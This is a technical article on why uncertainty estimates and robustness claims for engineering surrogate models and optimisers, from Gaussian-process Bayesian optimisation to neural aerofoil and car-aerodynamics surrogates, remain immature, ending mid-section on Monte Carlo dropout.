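# Uncertainty and robustness in AI metamodels and optimisation: why the methods remain immature

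## What surrogate models and optimisers are, and what a claim of confidence means

A surrogate model, also called a metamodel or emulator, is a fast approximation of a slow simulation or experiment. Engineers run the simulation or experiment for a limited number of inputs, then fit a statistical model or a neural network to the input-output pairs. An optimiser is a procedure that searches for the inputs that give the best value of an objective, such as the lowest drag or cost. Engineers often use the two together because a search can need thousands of evaluations, which a surrogate is fast enough to provide.

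In *Design and Analysis of Computer Experiments*, Sacks, Welch and colleagues (1989) described fitting a surrogate, a fast predictor, to the output of slow computer codes, using a statistical model that also estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. Estimating this likely error numerically is called uncertainty quantification (UQ). Machine learning has since spread surrogates across science and engineering, but Jakeman, Barba and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verification and Validation for Trustworthy Scientific Machine Learning* that good practice for making these models trustworthy has lagged behind their use. Whether the methods are immature depends on what a claim of confidence asserts and how it could be checked.

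### One aerofoil, from simulation to final check

An aerofoil is the cross-section of a wing. To find its drag without a wind tunnel, engineers divide the surrounding air into a grid of small cells and solve approximate equations of fluid motion on that grid, a technique called computational fluid dynamics (CFD). The time this takes varies widely. In *Applying Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Process Regression to Computational Fluid Dynamics Problems* (2021), simulating one flow around an ice-covered aerofoil takes about an hour on 24 processor cores. In *Uncertainty-Aware Data-Based Method for Fast and Reliable Shape Optimization* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a single simulation takes minutes, but a full search for the best shape by simulation takes most of two days.

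The team, at Tsinghua University, first built a database by simulating 1,420 aerofoil shapes with varied geometries and pressure patterns at randomly drawn speeds between Mach 0.65 and 0.80 (Mach 1 is the speed of sound). They kept the 17,386 simulations that converged on a solution. Dropping the rest is understandable, but it leaves the surrogate with no data on flows that the solver could not handle.

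They trained a neural network on 82% of these simulations and tested it on the rest. The network predicts the drag at a given Mach number from the aerofoil's shape and the pressure and friction along its surface at cruising speed. Because the cruise flow is an input, every new candidate still requires one real simulation. The average error on the test simulations was below two drag counts, where one count is 0.0001 of drag coefficient.

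The optimiser then searched for the shape with the lowest average drag at six speeds from Mach 0.71 to 0.76, with lift fixed and with limits on area, thickness and pitching moment. It was an evolutionary algorithm, which keeps a population of candidate shapes, mutates and recombines them, and retains the better ones. It started from 64 shapes and ran for 50 rounds of 32, evaluating 1,664 candidates in total. Simulating each of them at all six speeds took 9,984 CFD runs and 41.6 hours. When the surrogate predicted the six drag values, in about a tenth of a second, the search took 1,696 runs and 7.7 hours. The database had already taken 830 hours of computing, so the surrogate saves time overall only if it is reused for further searches.

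The last step was to simulate the winning designs with CFD. For one starting shape, a standard test aerofoil named RAE2822, the search on a plain surrogate predicted a drag saving of 92.9 counts, averaged over five runs, but CFD gave 65.4. The surrogate overestimated the saving by an average of 27.5 counts, even though the average error on the test simulations was below two counts. In another version, the surrogate also returned an error estimate, and the optimiser ranked candidates by the pessimistic end of it. That search predicted a saving of 91.6 counts, and CFD gave 87.5.

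Other teams keep running simulations during the search. *Surrogate-assisted airfoil optimization in rarefied gas flows* (2025) starts with 40 simulated designs and adds four more in each of 50 rounds, for a total of 240, refitting the surrogate as it goes. This corrects errors near the promising designs. In the Tsinghua workflow, the surrogate and its errors stay fixed until the final check.

### Why a repeatable simulator still leaves uncertainty

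Researchers divide uncertainty into aleatoric uncertainty (engineers often write "aleatory"), which comes from real variability in the outcome, and epistemic uncertainty, which comes from limited data or an imperfect model. More data can reduce only the epistemic kind. Nemani, Biggio and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Engineering Design and Health Prognostics*, list sensor noise, manufacturing tolerances and varying loads as aleatoric sources, and scarce training data, poorly chosen network architectures and missing inputs as epistemic ones. They illustrate epistemic uncertainty with a function of two variables. A model given 50 samples and only one of the variables was very uncertain. Adding the missing variable reduced the uncertainty substantially, and increasing the sample to 100 reduced it further.

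For a prediction *y* at input *x*, with training data *D* and model parameters *θ*, the split has a standard form:

$$\mathrm{Var}(y\mid x,D)=\mathbb{E}_{\theta}\big[\mathrm{Var}(y\mid x,\theta)\big]+\mathrm{Var}_{\theta}\big[\mathbb{E}(y\mid x,\theta)\big]$$

The first term on the right is the aleatoric part, the scatter that would remain if the parameters were known. The other term is the epistemic part, which measures how far the predictions of different plausible models disagree. Suppose three equally plausible networks predict 198, 200 and 205 counts for the same aerofoil. Their mean is 201 and their variance is about 8.7, so the epistemic standard deviation is about 2.9 counts.

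A typical CFD solver is deterministic, meaning that the same shape and settings give the same drag every time, so its results add no aleatoric uncertainty. A surrogate of the solver still has errors, for two reasons. It has to interpolate between the sampled shapes, and many different curves fit the same points. It may also be unable to reproduce the points it was trained on, and more data may not fix that. In the Tsinghua study, the average error was about 1.7 drag counts on the training simulations and about 1.8 on unseen ones, so little of the error came from the shapes being new.

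Tangsali, Nabian and colleagues (2026) fitted a scatter term to deterministic simulations in *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates*, a study by the chip maker NVIDIA of surrogates for computer-aided engineering. The term was not zero, even though deterministic simulations have no random scatter. They interpret it as model discrepancy, the part of the simulated flow that the surrogate fails to reproduce, and warn against reading it as physical randomness. The label "aleatoric" on a plot of surrogate error could refer to either, so readers should check which is meant.

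Real variability can still enter a deterministic simulation through its inputs. *A Comparison for Non-Specialists of Workflow Steps and Similarity of Factor Rankings* (2025) gives the example of a deterministic water-quality simulator driven by daily rainfall, which produces different outputs for June 1990 and June 1991. For an aerofoil, the equivalent would be gusts or small differences between manufactured wings. Some simulators also give noisy answers. Large eddy simulations compute the larger turbulent swirls directly, take hours or days, and average the turbulence over a finite time. The objective therefore contains noise, as Talnikar and Blonigan (2014) explain in *Parallel Optimization for LES*.

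Researchers disagree about whether epistemic uncertainty should be defined as "reducible" uncertainty. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) constructs a case in which the uncertainty equals that of a fair coin toss, no amount of data from the usual source reduces it, and a single observation of a different kind removes it completely. Similarly, more simulations of an aerofoil below Mach 0.80 may never settle what happens at Mach 0.90, while one simulation at Mach 0.90 would settle a good deal. A definition that says "more data could reduce it" therefore needs to specify which data. This matters whenever a surrogate's error estimate is based on one narrow database.

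### Error against the simulator, error against reality

All the errors so far are differences between the surrogate and the simulator. The simulator has errors of its own. The usual aerofoil simulations solve averaged equations, which *Packed-Ensemble Surrogate Models for Fluid Flow Estimation Arround Airfoil Geometries* (2023) describes as approximations of the full equations of fluid motion. For any design,

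reality − surrogate = (reality − simulator) + (simulator − surrogate).

In a hypothetical example, the surrogate predicts 200 counts with an interval of 195 to 205, the simulator gives 203, and a wind tunnel measures 215. The interval is correct as a claim about the simulator but wrong as a claim about the wing. More simulations would shrink the 3-count gap between the surrogate and the simulator, but not the 12-count gap between the simulator and the wind tunnel.

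Published accuracy figures often measure only how closely a surrogate matches its simulator. *ShapeBench* (Fazliani, Chawla and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 103 aerodynamic design tasks, includes an aerofoil surrogate with an average drag error as low as 0.37% where the air flows smoothly along the surface. At the best design found for lift-to-drag ratio, the discrepancy was about 9%. Both figures compare the surrogate with a fast aerofoil simulator, and wind tunnel measurements could differ from the results of either.

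Jakeman and colleagues separate these matters using two terms from computational engineering. Verification checks whether the code solves its equations correctly, and validation checks whether the equations, or the training data, represent the physical system well enough for the purpose. They also list the sources of error that a full statement of uncertainty should cover: numerical approximation, unknown inputs, unknown parameters, the structure of the model, finite training data, and training that stops at a poor solution. An error bar from one surrogate usually reflects only some of these, which they regard as typically insufficient. Physical measurements are needed for the rest. Kennedy and O'Hagan's *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models* gives a statistical method for using such measurements to learn a simulator's unknown parameters. They call this fitting "calibration", a word used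 in a different sense below.

### Intervals, and how to check them

A prediction interval is a range meant to contain the true value with a stated probability, such as 95%. Coverage is the share of true values that fall inside their intervals. For a surrogate, the true value is normally the simulator's output.

Suppose a surrogate gives 95% intervals for 200 aerofoils it has never seen, and 168 of the simulated drags fall inside. Coverage is 168/200, or 84%. Even perfect intervals would not hit 95% exactly in every sample of 200. The standard error of the observed share, if the true rate were 95%, is

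$$\sqrt{\frac{0.95\times 0.05}{200}}\approx 0.0154,$$

about 1.5 percentage points. The shortfall is 11 points, more than seven standard errors. In plain counts, one expects 10 misses and there were 32. Chance does not explain that. The intervals are too narrow, or centred in the wrong place.

This calculation assumes that the 200 results are independent, which may not hold. If they came from 20 aerofoils at ten speeds each, and the ten results for one shape tended to succeed or fail together, they might amount to as few as 20 independent tests. The standard error would rise to about 4.9 points, and the same shortfall would be a little over two standard errors, which is suspicious but no longer conclusive. The Tsinghua database has about 12 simulations per shape, so the problem can arise in practice.

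Uninformative intervals can still have high coverage. If every aerofoil is given the interval from 0 to 1,000 counts, all 200 drags will fall inside. The surrogate is not overconfident, but an engineer choosing between a design at 200 counts and one at 230 learns nothing from it. These intervals would fail a strict check, because 100% is also too far from 95%. However, intervals could pass that check if every new aerofoil were given the range that holds the middle 95% of all drags in the training data. Coverage on similar aerofoils would be close to 95%, but the intervals still would not distinguish one shape from another. Sharpness, meaning how narrow the intervals are, therefore needs to be reported alongside coverage. Narrower intervals are better only if their coverage holds up. Overconfident intervals mislead, and underconfident ones, as Nemani and colleagues point out, lead to excessive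 caution and waste the model.

Calibration here means agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, so 50% intervals should contain half of the true values and 90% intervals should contain nine in ten. The word also refers to adjusting a model to achieve this agreement. Yang and colleagues stretched or shrank their intervals until 90% of the training results fell inside, with 5% on each side. On the test simulations, 89.5% fell inside. The agreement was not as close at every level, and across nine levels from 10% to 90% the average gap between stated and observed frequency was about five percentage points. The misses at 90% were also uneven, with 6.9% of true drags above the interval and 3.6% below. Misses above the interval matter more to someone minimising drag, because the design then has more drag than the interval indicated.

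These checks apply to test cases resembling the training data. A distribution shift is a difference between the conditions of training and the conditions of use. It often brings extrapolation, which is prediction for inputs outside the range of the training data. Some test sets include a shift deliberately. *A Geometry-Aware Message Passing Neural Network for Modeling Aerodynamics over Airfoils* (2024) describes a 2024 competition on aerofoil flows in which entrants trained their models on 103 simulations and were tested on 200 cases like those and 496 unlike them. Tangsali and colleagues note that calibration on familiar cases may not carry over to unfamiliar ones. A coverage figure alone does not show whether the error bars widen for unfamiliar designs.

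An optimiser can cause an unintended shift because it moves towards whatever shapes score best, including those that are rare in the database. Yang and colleagues concede that their surrogate does not reliably generalise to such shapes. However, unfamiliar shapes are not always harder to predict. One of the three starting aerofoils in their study was thinner than any in the training set, yet the initial errors around it were not much larger than elsewhere. They attribute this to the simulated cruise flow among the network's inputs.

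### Three meanings of robustness

"Robust" causes more confusion than any other word in this literature, because authors apply it to predictions, to designs and to optimisers.

A robust prediction keeps its accuracy and coverage when the inputs or conditions change. In the aerofoil example, this would mean that the 90% intervals still contain about 90% of the true drag values for the shapes the optimiser ends up with.

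A robust design still performs well when its dimensions, materials or operating conditions vary. A wing that has very low drag at Mach 0.73 and high drag at 0.74 is fragile, however accurately the surrogate predicts both values. Averaging drag over six speeds, as the Tsinghua team did, is a simple guard against this. *Efficient Robust Optimization via an Adaptive Mono-Level Gaussian Process Surrogate* (2026) lists more formal measures: statistical moments such as the mean and variance of performance, quantiles, and the probability of failure. A design's 95% drag quantile, for instance, is the drag level it stays below in 95% of the conditions considered.

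A robust optimiser keeps performing when the problem, its size or the random seed changes. Fazliani and colleagues ranked optimisers on each group of tasks in their collection and compared the rankings using Spearman's coefficient, which is 1 for identical orderings and 0 for unrelated ones. The average was 0.013, so an optimiser's rank on one group barely predicted its rank on another. Two methods that led on a delta wing were among the weakest on a combat aircraft, and the ordering also changed with the number of evaluations allowed. Results also vary with the random seed. The five plain-surrogate searches from RAE2822 gave a confirmed saving of 65.4 counts with a reported standard error of 23.3, although some of that spread comes from errors in the surrogate.

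Robustness in one sense does not guarantee it in another. An optimiser that succeeds on every problem may still produce a fragile wing if the objective ignores variation. The different senses also share some mathematics, which makes them easier to confuse. Yang and colleagues used the formulas of robust design to penalise designs with uncertain predictions, which protects against errors in the surrogate but not against gusts.

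### Five tests of a mature method

A method is immature if it falls short of some standard, so the standard should be stated before the cases. The five tests used here draw partly on the 16 recommendations of Jakeman and colleagues, who treat trust as a matter of degree. The amount of evidence needed also depends on how a method is used. *Artificial Intelligence in Mechanical Engineering* (2026) calls for far stronger evidence for systems in safety-critical operation than for tools for exploring ideas, where a bad suggestion wastes a simulation.

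1. Its guarantee is stated. Someone has written down what the method promises, about which quantity and with what probability. "95% of simulated drags will fall inside the interval, for shapes drawn like those in the database" is a guarantee. "Reliable uncertainty estimates" is not, because no result could contradict it.

2. Its assumptions can be checked. One family of methods, conformal prediction, uses errors on held-back cases to set the width of its intervals. It reaches the chosen coverage without assuming any particular error distribution, provided the held-back cases and the new ones come from the same source. An engineer can examine that condition for a random sample of aerofoils. For a shape that an optimiser has just produced it is much harder to defend.

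3. It has been tested in conditions of use. A surrogate meant for a search needs testing at the designs the search reaches, and one meant for flight needs testing across the flight conditions. A random tenth of the training database is neither of these, though it is by far the easiest thing to test on.

4. It is routinely reported. Coverage and sharpness, with the failures included, appear in ordinary papers and engineering reports as a matter of habit, and not only in papers whose subject is uncertainty. Without that habit nobody can tell how often a sound method goes wrong in ordinary hands.

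5. Outsiders have confirmed it. People with no stake in the method have obtained similar results on problems they picked themselves. Developers choose the test cases, tune their own method with care and may tune the baseline, the existing method they compare it with, rather less. Given how little one aerodynamic task revealed about the next in ShapeBench, a success on the developers' own example is weak evidence even when everyone involved is scrupulous.

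## Gaussian-process surrogates and the search method built on their error bars

Yang and colleagues used their surrogate's error estimate to keep the search away from uncertain designs. An older method does roughly the opposite, spending some of its simulations on designs the surrogate is uncertain about because one of them may turn out to be the best. *Efficient Global Optimization of Expensive Black-Box Functions* (Jones, Schonlau and Welch, 1998) presents the best-known engineering version, the EGO algorithm. The paper opens with car-crash simulations that may take twenty hours each.

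The underlying model came from mining, where geologists in the early 1960s began to use core samples from scattered locations to estimate how much of a mineral lay in the ground between them. This technique is called kriging. In 1964 Harold Kushner used a similar model to decide where to evaluate an unknown function next, and statisticians including Welch later applied such models to slow computer codes. This kind of search is generally called Bayesian optimisation. It fits a probabilistic surrogate to the evaluations so far, uses the surrogate's predictions and error bars to pick the next input, evaluates the function there, and refits. According to *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization* (2018), engineers have designed systems this way since the 1960s, and the method has more recently become extremely popular for choosing the training settings of neural networks.

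### How a Gaussian process produces an error bar

A Gaussian process is a probability model for an unknown function. It treats the outputs at any finite set of inputs as jointly normal, so a known output at one design carries information about the outputs at others. Jones and colleagues write the output at design *x* as a constant *μ* plus a normally distributed deviation with standard deviation *σ*. A correlation function, or kernel, sets how closely the deviations at two designs are related:

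$$k(x,x')=\exp\Big(-\sum_{h}\theta_h\,|x_h-x'_h|^{p_h}\Big)$$

The sum runs over the inputs, such as an aerofoil's thickness and camber. A large *θ* for an input means the correlation fades over a short distance, which suits an input with a strong effect on the output. The exponent *p* lies between 1 and 2, and higher values suit smoother functions.

Suppose the engineer has simulated *n* designs and collected the outputs in a vector **y**. Let *R* be the matrix of correlations among those designs, *r* the vector of correlations between them and a new design, and **1** a vector of ones. The prediction at the new design (the posterior mean) and its variance are

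$$\hat y(x)=\hat\mu+r^{\top}R^{-1}(\mathbf y-\mathbf 1\hat\mu)$$

$$s^2(x)=\sigma^2\left[1-r^{\top}R^{-1}r+\frac{(1-\mathbf 1^{\top}R^{-1}r)^2}{\mathbf 1^{\top}R^{-1}\mathbf 1}\right]$$

The prediction is the overall mean adjusted towards the results of nearby simulations. In the variance, the term *r*ᵀ*R*⁻¹*r* is the reduction due to correlation with simulated designs, and the fraction adds the uncertainty from estimating *μ*. At a simulated design the variance is zero, because the simulator is deterministic. At points far from every simulated design, the correlations approach zero and the standard deviation rises to about *σ*.

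In a hypothetical case with one input, the mean is known to be 200 drag counts, *σ* is 10, *p* is 2, and the only simulation so far gave 212. The predictions and error bars then depend on distance as follows.

| Distance from the simulated design | Prediction (*θ* = 1) | Standard deviation (*θ* = 1) | Standard deviation (*θ* = 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 211.9 | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| 0.5 | 209.3 | 6.3 | 9.3 |
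| 2.0 | 200.2 | 10.0 | 10.0 |

Once *σ*, *θ* and *p* are fixed, the variance formula does not contain the outputs **y**. The error bars then depend on where the engineer ran simulations, not on how surprising the results were. Surprising results can widen the bars only by changing the estimates of *σ*, *θ* and *p*, so the accuracy of the bars depends heavily on those estimates.

### Expected improvement

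Suppose the aim is the lowest possible output and the best value so far is *f*min. The unknown output *Y* at a candidate design has a normal distribution with mean *ŷ* and standard deviation *s*. Simulating the candidate improves on the best value by max(*f*min − *Y*, 0). To find the average improvement, write *Y* = *ŷ* + *sZ*, where *Z* is a standard normal variable. There is an improvement only when *Z* is below *z* = (*f*min − *ŷ*)/*s*, so

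$$E[I]=\int_{-\infty}^{z}(f_{\min}-\hat y-st)\,\varphi(t)\,dt=(f_{\min}-\hat y)\,\Phi(z)+s\,\varphi(z),$$

where *φ* and *Φ* are the density and cumulative distribution of the standard normal. The last step uses the fact that the integral of *tφ*(*t*) up to *z* is −*φ*(*z*). Expected improvement rises when the prediction gets better and also when the error bar gets wider.

Suppose the best value is 10 and a candidate has a predicted mean of 10.5. If the candidate's standard deviation is 1, then *z* is −0.5 and the expected improvement is −0.5 × 0.309 + 1 × 0.352, or about 0.20. If the standard deviation is 0.5, *z* is −1 and the expected improvement is −0.5 × 0.159 + 0.5 × 0.242, or about 0.04. A safer candidate, with a predicted mean of 9.95 and a standard deviation of 0.1, has an expected improvement of about 0.07. The search therefore simulates the first candidate if its standard deviation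 is 1 but the safer one if that standard deviation is halved, even though neither predicted mean has changed.

EGO begins with about ten simulations per input, spread evenly over the design space. It fits the Gaussian process, simulates the design with the highest expected improvement, and repeats these steps until the highest expected improvement falls below 1% of the best value found. Jones and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a function of one variable that has two dips. After five evaluations, a search that always samples the lowest predicted value settles in the shallower dip, near 2.8. EGO also samples there first, but the error bar there then shrinks sharply, and EGO next samples at 8.8, in the unexplored region.

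EGO simulates every design it selects, so the best value it reports is a real simulation result. A wrong error bar can waste runs or leave the search in a local minimum that isn't the lowest, but it can't make EGO report a good value that no simulation produced. That can happen in searches that can't run new simulations.

### Checking the bars before trusting them

Jones and colleagues insisted on testing the surrogate before using it to guide the search. They left out each simulated design in turn, predicted its output from the others, and divided the error by the predicted standard error. If the surrogate is sound, nearly all of these standardised errors should lie between −3 and 3. On the Goldstein–Price test function, with 21 evaluations, one was about 4 and the rest showed a trend. After they replaced the outputs with their logarithms, all 21 fell within the limits. The predictions were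 still poor, but the error bars now reflected that.

With only 21 points, the check can miss substantial problems. If the standard errors were two thirds of their proper size, and the standardised errors were independent and normal, all 21 would still fall within the limits about 38% of the time. The team also compared the errors with a normal distribution on a plot, which gives more information than the limits alone.

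Results on four standard test functions show the effect of error bars that are slightly too small. On the two functions with two inputs, EGO stopped after 28 and 32 evaluations with errors of 0.2% and 0.1%. On Hartman 3 and Hartman 6, with three and six inputs, it stopped after 34 and 84 evaluations with errors of 1.7% and 1.9%, above the 1% target. It needed 121 evaluations to get within 1% on Hartman 6. Jones and colleagues said EGO stopped early because the standard error leaves out the uncertainty in the estimated settings and because expected improvement counts the gain from only one more evaluation. Requiring the stopping rule to hold twice in a row reduced the Hartman errors to 0.5% and 0.6%.

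The leave-one-out check is still taught, for instance in Welch's lecture slides *Part 2: Global Optimization* (2023), but designers seem to have moved away from it in practice. Nemani and colleagues observe that engineering designers use a Gaussian process's uncertainty mainly to choose the next sample, and make little effort to evaluate its quality in the finished surrogate. They suggest this is because designers predict only within preset bounds and seldom need to extrapolate.

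### Estimated settings treated as known

The variance formula assumes that *σ* and *θ* are known, but software estimates them from the same few simulations, usually by maximum likelihood, which picks the values that make the observed outputs most probable. The software then uses these estimates in the formula as if they were exact. Jones and colleagues called this a "theoretical sleight of hand" and expected it to understate the error slightly in small samples. In the table above, at a distance of 0.5, the standard deviation is 6.3 counts if *θ* is estimated as 1 and 9.3 if it is estimated as 4. An error bar calculated from a single estimate does not account for this uncertainty about *θ*.

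In *The Correct Kriging Variance Estimated by Bootstrapping*, Den Hertog, Kleijnen and Siem (2006) proved that the classic formula is wrong when the settings are estimated, and showed that it understates the variance on average. Kleijnen and Mehdad (2013) explain that the bias arises because the prediction is no longer a linear function of the data when the data also determine the settings. Parametric bootstrapping corrects this by using the fitted model to generate many artificial data sets, at both the simulated designs and the new one. The settings are then re-estimated for each data set, so the spread of errors includes the uncertainty that the formula leaves out. Den Hertog and colleagues found the same understatement in several artificial examples and one real case.

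The effect of this bias on a search is less clear. Later work at the same university, *Classic Kriging versus Kriging with Bootstrapping or Conditional Simulation*, concludes that practitioners may ignore the bias because the classic formula gives acceptable intervals and acceptable estimates of the best design. The problem looks more serious for simulations with random output. In *Estimating the variance of the predictor in stochastic Kriging*, Kleijnen and Mehdad repeated an entire single-server simulation study many times to measure how much the predictions varied, and found that the usual formula significantly understated this variation.

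Gaussian-process error bars can also be unreliable when the sample is very small. *Active Learning for Calibrating Entangling Gates via Surrogate-Based Optimization* (2026) fits Gaussian processes to the performance of quantum-computer operations with three adjustable inputs. With only ten training points, the stated uncertainty failed to cover the actual error at any noise level. When one of those points was near a good setting, the surrogate still located a nearly optimal setting before any further search.

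### A search that never arrives

Jones and colleagues conjectured that EGO, if run forever, would sample arbitrarily close to every design and so could not miss the best one. Bull (2011), in *Convergence rates of efficient global optimization algorithms*, examined how far this holds for expected improvement.

If its settings are fixed in advance, the search converges on the minimum of any function in a class defined by the kernel, roughly the functions as smooth as the surrogate's own predictions. The guaranteed rate is slow. For the smoother kernels, the bound on the remaining gap shrinks in proportion to *n*^(−1/*d*), where *n* is the number of evaluations and *d* the number of inputs, so halving the bound with six inputs takes 64 times as many evaluations. This is a worst case, and searches usually do much better.

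Even this guarantee can fail when the software estimates the settings by maximum likelihood. Bull proved that, for kernels of finite smoothness, there are smooth functions on which the search stays a fixed distance above the minimum for ever, with a probability as close to 1 as one likes. This happens because the estimate of *σ*² is a sum of squares divided by *n*, and the sum is bounded for any function in the kernel's class. If evaluations keep landing where the model already predicts the function well, the estimate of *σ* shrinks at least as fast as 1/√*n*. The error bars then shrink everywhere, including in unsampled regions, and the expected improvement there can fall too fast for the search ever to visit them.

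Bull's counterexample is constant over intervals. A Gaussian process assigns probability zero to such functions, but an engineer might well want to minimise one. The theorem does not establish how common these functions are, and it does not cover the infinitely smooth kernel (*p* = 2) that Jones and colleagues used in their tests.

Bull restores convergence by no longer dividing the variance estimate by *n*. After 100 evaluations this makes the error bars ten times as wide as the maximum-likelihood ones, which Bull concedes is an odd estimate for anyone who believes the model. The bars can then no longer be claimed to describe likely error. Another remedy keeps the usual estimates but picks a random design at a small fraction of steps. Both convergence guarantees still require the function to belong to the kernel's class, and no finite set of evaluations can confirm that it does, because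 the function may have a narrow spike between the sampled points.

### Kernels that do not suit the function

Most standard kernels, including the one above, assume the same degree of smoothness across the whole design space. Drag that is nearly flat at lower speeds and climbs steeply near Mach 0.8 violates that assumption. An estimate of *θ* that compromises between the two regions makes the error bars too wide on the flat part and too narrow on the steep part.

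*Transfer Learning Architectures for Scalable Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization* (Lee, Errington and colleagues, 2026) compared four Gaussian-process surrogates with eleven neural networks on nine tasks, using 20 random seeds for each. The searches combined approximate evaluations with accurate ones that took more resources. The study measured performance by regret, the gap between the best design found and the true optimum. On two versions of the smooth, two-input Branin function, the standard Gaussian process came first, with average regrets of 0.07 and 0.05, against 0.43 and 1.24 for the best network. On a search of covalent organic frameworks, which are porous crystals, it finished with a regret of 6.55, against 0.41 for the best network. It also did worse than the best network on three other molecular tasks, and was competitive on a materials task where good candidates were plentiful.

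Lee and colleagues attribute the losses mainly to the kernel, and note that the gap was already visible at the first expensive evaluation, before a shortage of data could explain it. But they also tested a Gaussian process whose kernel was learned by a neural network, and it did little better on the crystals. Some of the losses may therefore come from how they compressed the molecular descriptions into a few numbers, or from other assumptions of the Gaussian process.

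### Data chosen by the search

A search evaluates mostly promising designs, so its surrogate learns from an uneven sample of the function. Foldager, Hansen and colleagues (2023) measured the effect in *On the role of Model Uncertainties in Bayesian Optimization*. They took ten test functions in each dimension from one to ten and ran every search from ten different starts, for 1,000 runs per surrogate. Each run used ten random evaluations and 90 chosen by expected improvement. For comparison, they trained the same surrogates on 100 random evaluations, then checked the calibration of both versions on 1,000 random points.

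Foldager and colleagues measure calibration error as the average squared difference between stated and observed frequencies. For Gaussian processes it was 0.003 after random sampling and 0.017 after a search, which correspond to typical gaps of about 5 and 13 percentage points. Calibration also worsened for random forests (averages of many decision trees), ensembles of neural networks and Bayesian neural networks. These figures cover the whole design space, but a search depends mainly on good error bars in the regions it might visit next, and Foldager and colleagues doubt that the usual test suits this purpose.

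### Does better calibration improve the search?

If a halved error bar can redirect the search, correcting the bars should help. *Calibrated Uncertainty Estimation Improves Bayesian Optimization* (Deshpande and Kuleshov, 2021) proposes correcting them at every step, before choosing the next point. The method leaves out each evaluated point in turn, records where the true value falls in the predicted distribution, and uses the results to stretch or shrink the predicted standard deviations.

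The clearest example is the one-dimensional Forrester function. Both searches started from three points that missed the region between 0.6 and 0.9, which contains the minimum. The plain Gaussian process was overconfident and stayed near a local minimum at about 0.2. The recalibrated version widened its error bars, explored that region immediately and found the true minimum. When the starting points lay near the minimum, the two did about equally well. On further test functions the recalibrated search reached the minimum in fewer steps on average, though the published comparison of calibration averages only five repetitions per function. *Calibrated Regression Against An Adversary Without Regret* (2023) also reports lower minima with a related method, again averaged over five runs.

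Deshpande and Kuleshov support the method with a theorem that calibrated predictions give the right average for quantities such as improvement. The theorem averages over designs drawn from a fixed distribution, whereas a search picks designs for their high expected improvement. It does not guarantee that the estimate is right for the particular design picked.

The larger experiment by Foldager and colleagues had a different result. Across all surrogates, worse calibration was associated with higher regret, with a correlation of 0.28. Within a single type of surrogate, the correlation vanished (0.02 for Gaussian processes) or even reversed (for Bayesian neural networks). The overall correlation arose because some types were both better calibrated and better at searching. Recalibrating with the same leave-one-out approach reduced the calibration error of Gaussian processes from 0.017 to 0.012,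 but their final regret barely changed, from 0.0013 to 0.0012. The calibration error of random forests fell more, from 0.039 to 0.014, yet their regret rose from 0.032 to 0.040.

Small samples are one possible explanation. With 20 independent points, the observed coverage of perfect 90% intervals has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so recalibration can adjust for an error that is only chance. In a separate test, which involved choosing the settings of a network that recognises handwritten digits, recalibration raised the Gaussian process's calibration error from 0.019 to 0.041.

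Foldager and colleagues also multiplied the error bars by constants between 0.01 and 100. Moderate changes had little effect on regret, but it rose quickly once the calibration error passed about 0.08. For the same calibration error, overconfident surrogates did better than underconfident ones. Very wide bars are harmful because they dominate expected improvement. With a standard deviation of 100 in the earlier example, expected improvement is about 39.6, and the half-point disadvantage in the prediction lowers it by only 0.25. The search then ranks designs almost entirely by their uncertainty rather than their predicted values.

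The Forrester result and the 1,000-run averages can both be right. Recalibration can free a search that is stuck because its surrogate is overconfident, but such cases seem too rare, or the corrections too noisy, to improve the average.

Later results have not settled the matter. *Graph-Based Bayesian Optimization for Quantum Circuit Architecture Search with Uncertainty Calibrated Surrogates* (2025) reports better results in batches where the error bars were better calibrated. Its surrogate is a neural network, and the association between batches could have other causes. Ong (2026), in *Bayesian Optimisation Using Product-of-Experts Gaussian Process Models with Uncertainty Calibration*, tested a surrogate that combines several small Gaussian processes, since the computation needed for a single one grows with the cube of the number of data points. Such combinations overstate their uncertainty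 because each small model trains on a separate part of the data, according to *Information-Based Calibration of Uncertainty Quantification in Product-of-Experts Gaussian Process Models* (2026). With a correction for this, Ong's search had 0.9% less regret and 39.4% less computational overhead than one using a single Gaussian process. The comparison changes the model and the calibration together, so the tiny gain in regret cannot be attributed to calibration.

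Like Foldager's team, Lee and colleagues found in their tests that calibration did not predict how well a surrogate searched. They also varied the search rule. On the crystal task, a neural surrogate that always chose the candidate with the best prediction finished with a regret of 0.88. Regret rose to 6.13 when its uncertainty estimates guided exploration. The Gaussian process did badly under either rule, with a regret of 6.60 when it used expected improvement and 6.71 when it ignored its error bars. Its predictions ranked the candidates poorly, and recalibrating the error bars would not have changed those predictions.

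## Neural surrogates for car aerodynamics and crash tests

The Gaussian processes described so far predict one number from a handful of inputs. A car designer often wants the pressure at every point on the body, and a crash engineer wants the movement of hundreds of thousands of points over time. Neural networks can learn to predict these fields from simulations, but an ordinary network returns a prediction without an error bar.

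Tangsali and colleagues compared three established ways of adding error bars. They work for NVIDIA, whose PhysicsNeMo package runs both the network they tested, GeoTransolver, and the three uncertainty methods. NVIDIA has an interest in showing that the package produces useful error bars, but little obvious reason to favour one method over another, since it invented none of them.

The main data set, *DrivAerStar* (Qiu, Kuang and colleagues, 2025), contains simulations of the airflow around 12,000 car shapes with three kinds of rear body. Their reported average error against wind-tunnel measurements is 1.04%. The NVIDIA team trained its surrogates on 3,252 fastbacks, whose roofs slope down to the tail. It tested them on 100 new fastbacks, 100 notchbacks, which have a separate boot, and 100 estatebacks, which have a long roof and a blunt rear. The surrogates predict the pressure on the car's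 surface and the friction of the air along it.

Two smaller comparisons leave out the deep ensemble. One uses AirFRANS, a collection of simulated flows around aerofoils, and tests the methods at angles of attack (the angle between the aerofoil and the oncoming air) outside the training range. The other uses 150 simulated frontal crashes in which the thickness of 33 components varies by up to 20%.

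### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout began as a way to stop networks from fitting their training data too closely. At each training step, the software sets a random share of the network's internal signals to zero, so that the network cannot rely too heavily on any of them. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, proposed leaving this on when the trained network makes predictions. An engineer passes the same car through the network *T* times, gets *T* slightly different pressure fields, and uses their mean *ȳ* as the prediction. The variance at each point is

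$$\mathrm{Var}(y)\approx\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(\hat y_t-\bar y)^2+\frac{1}{\tau}$$

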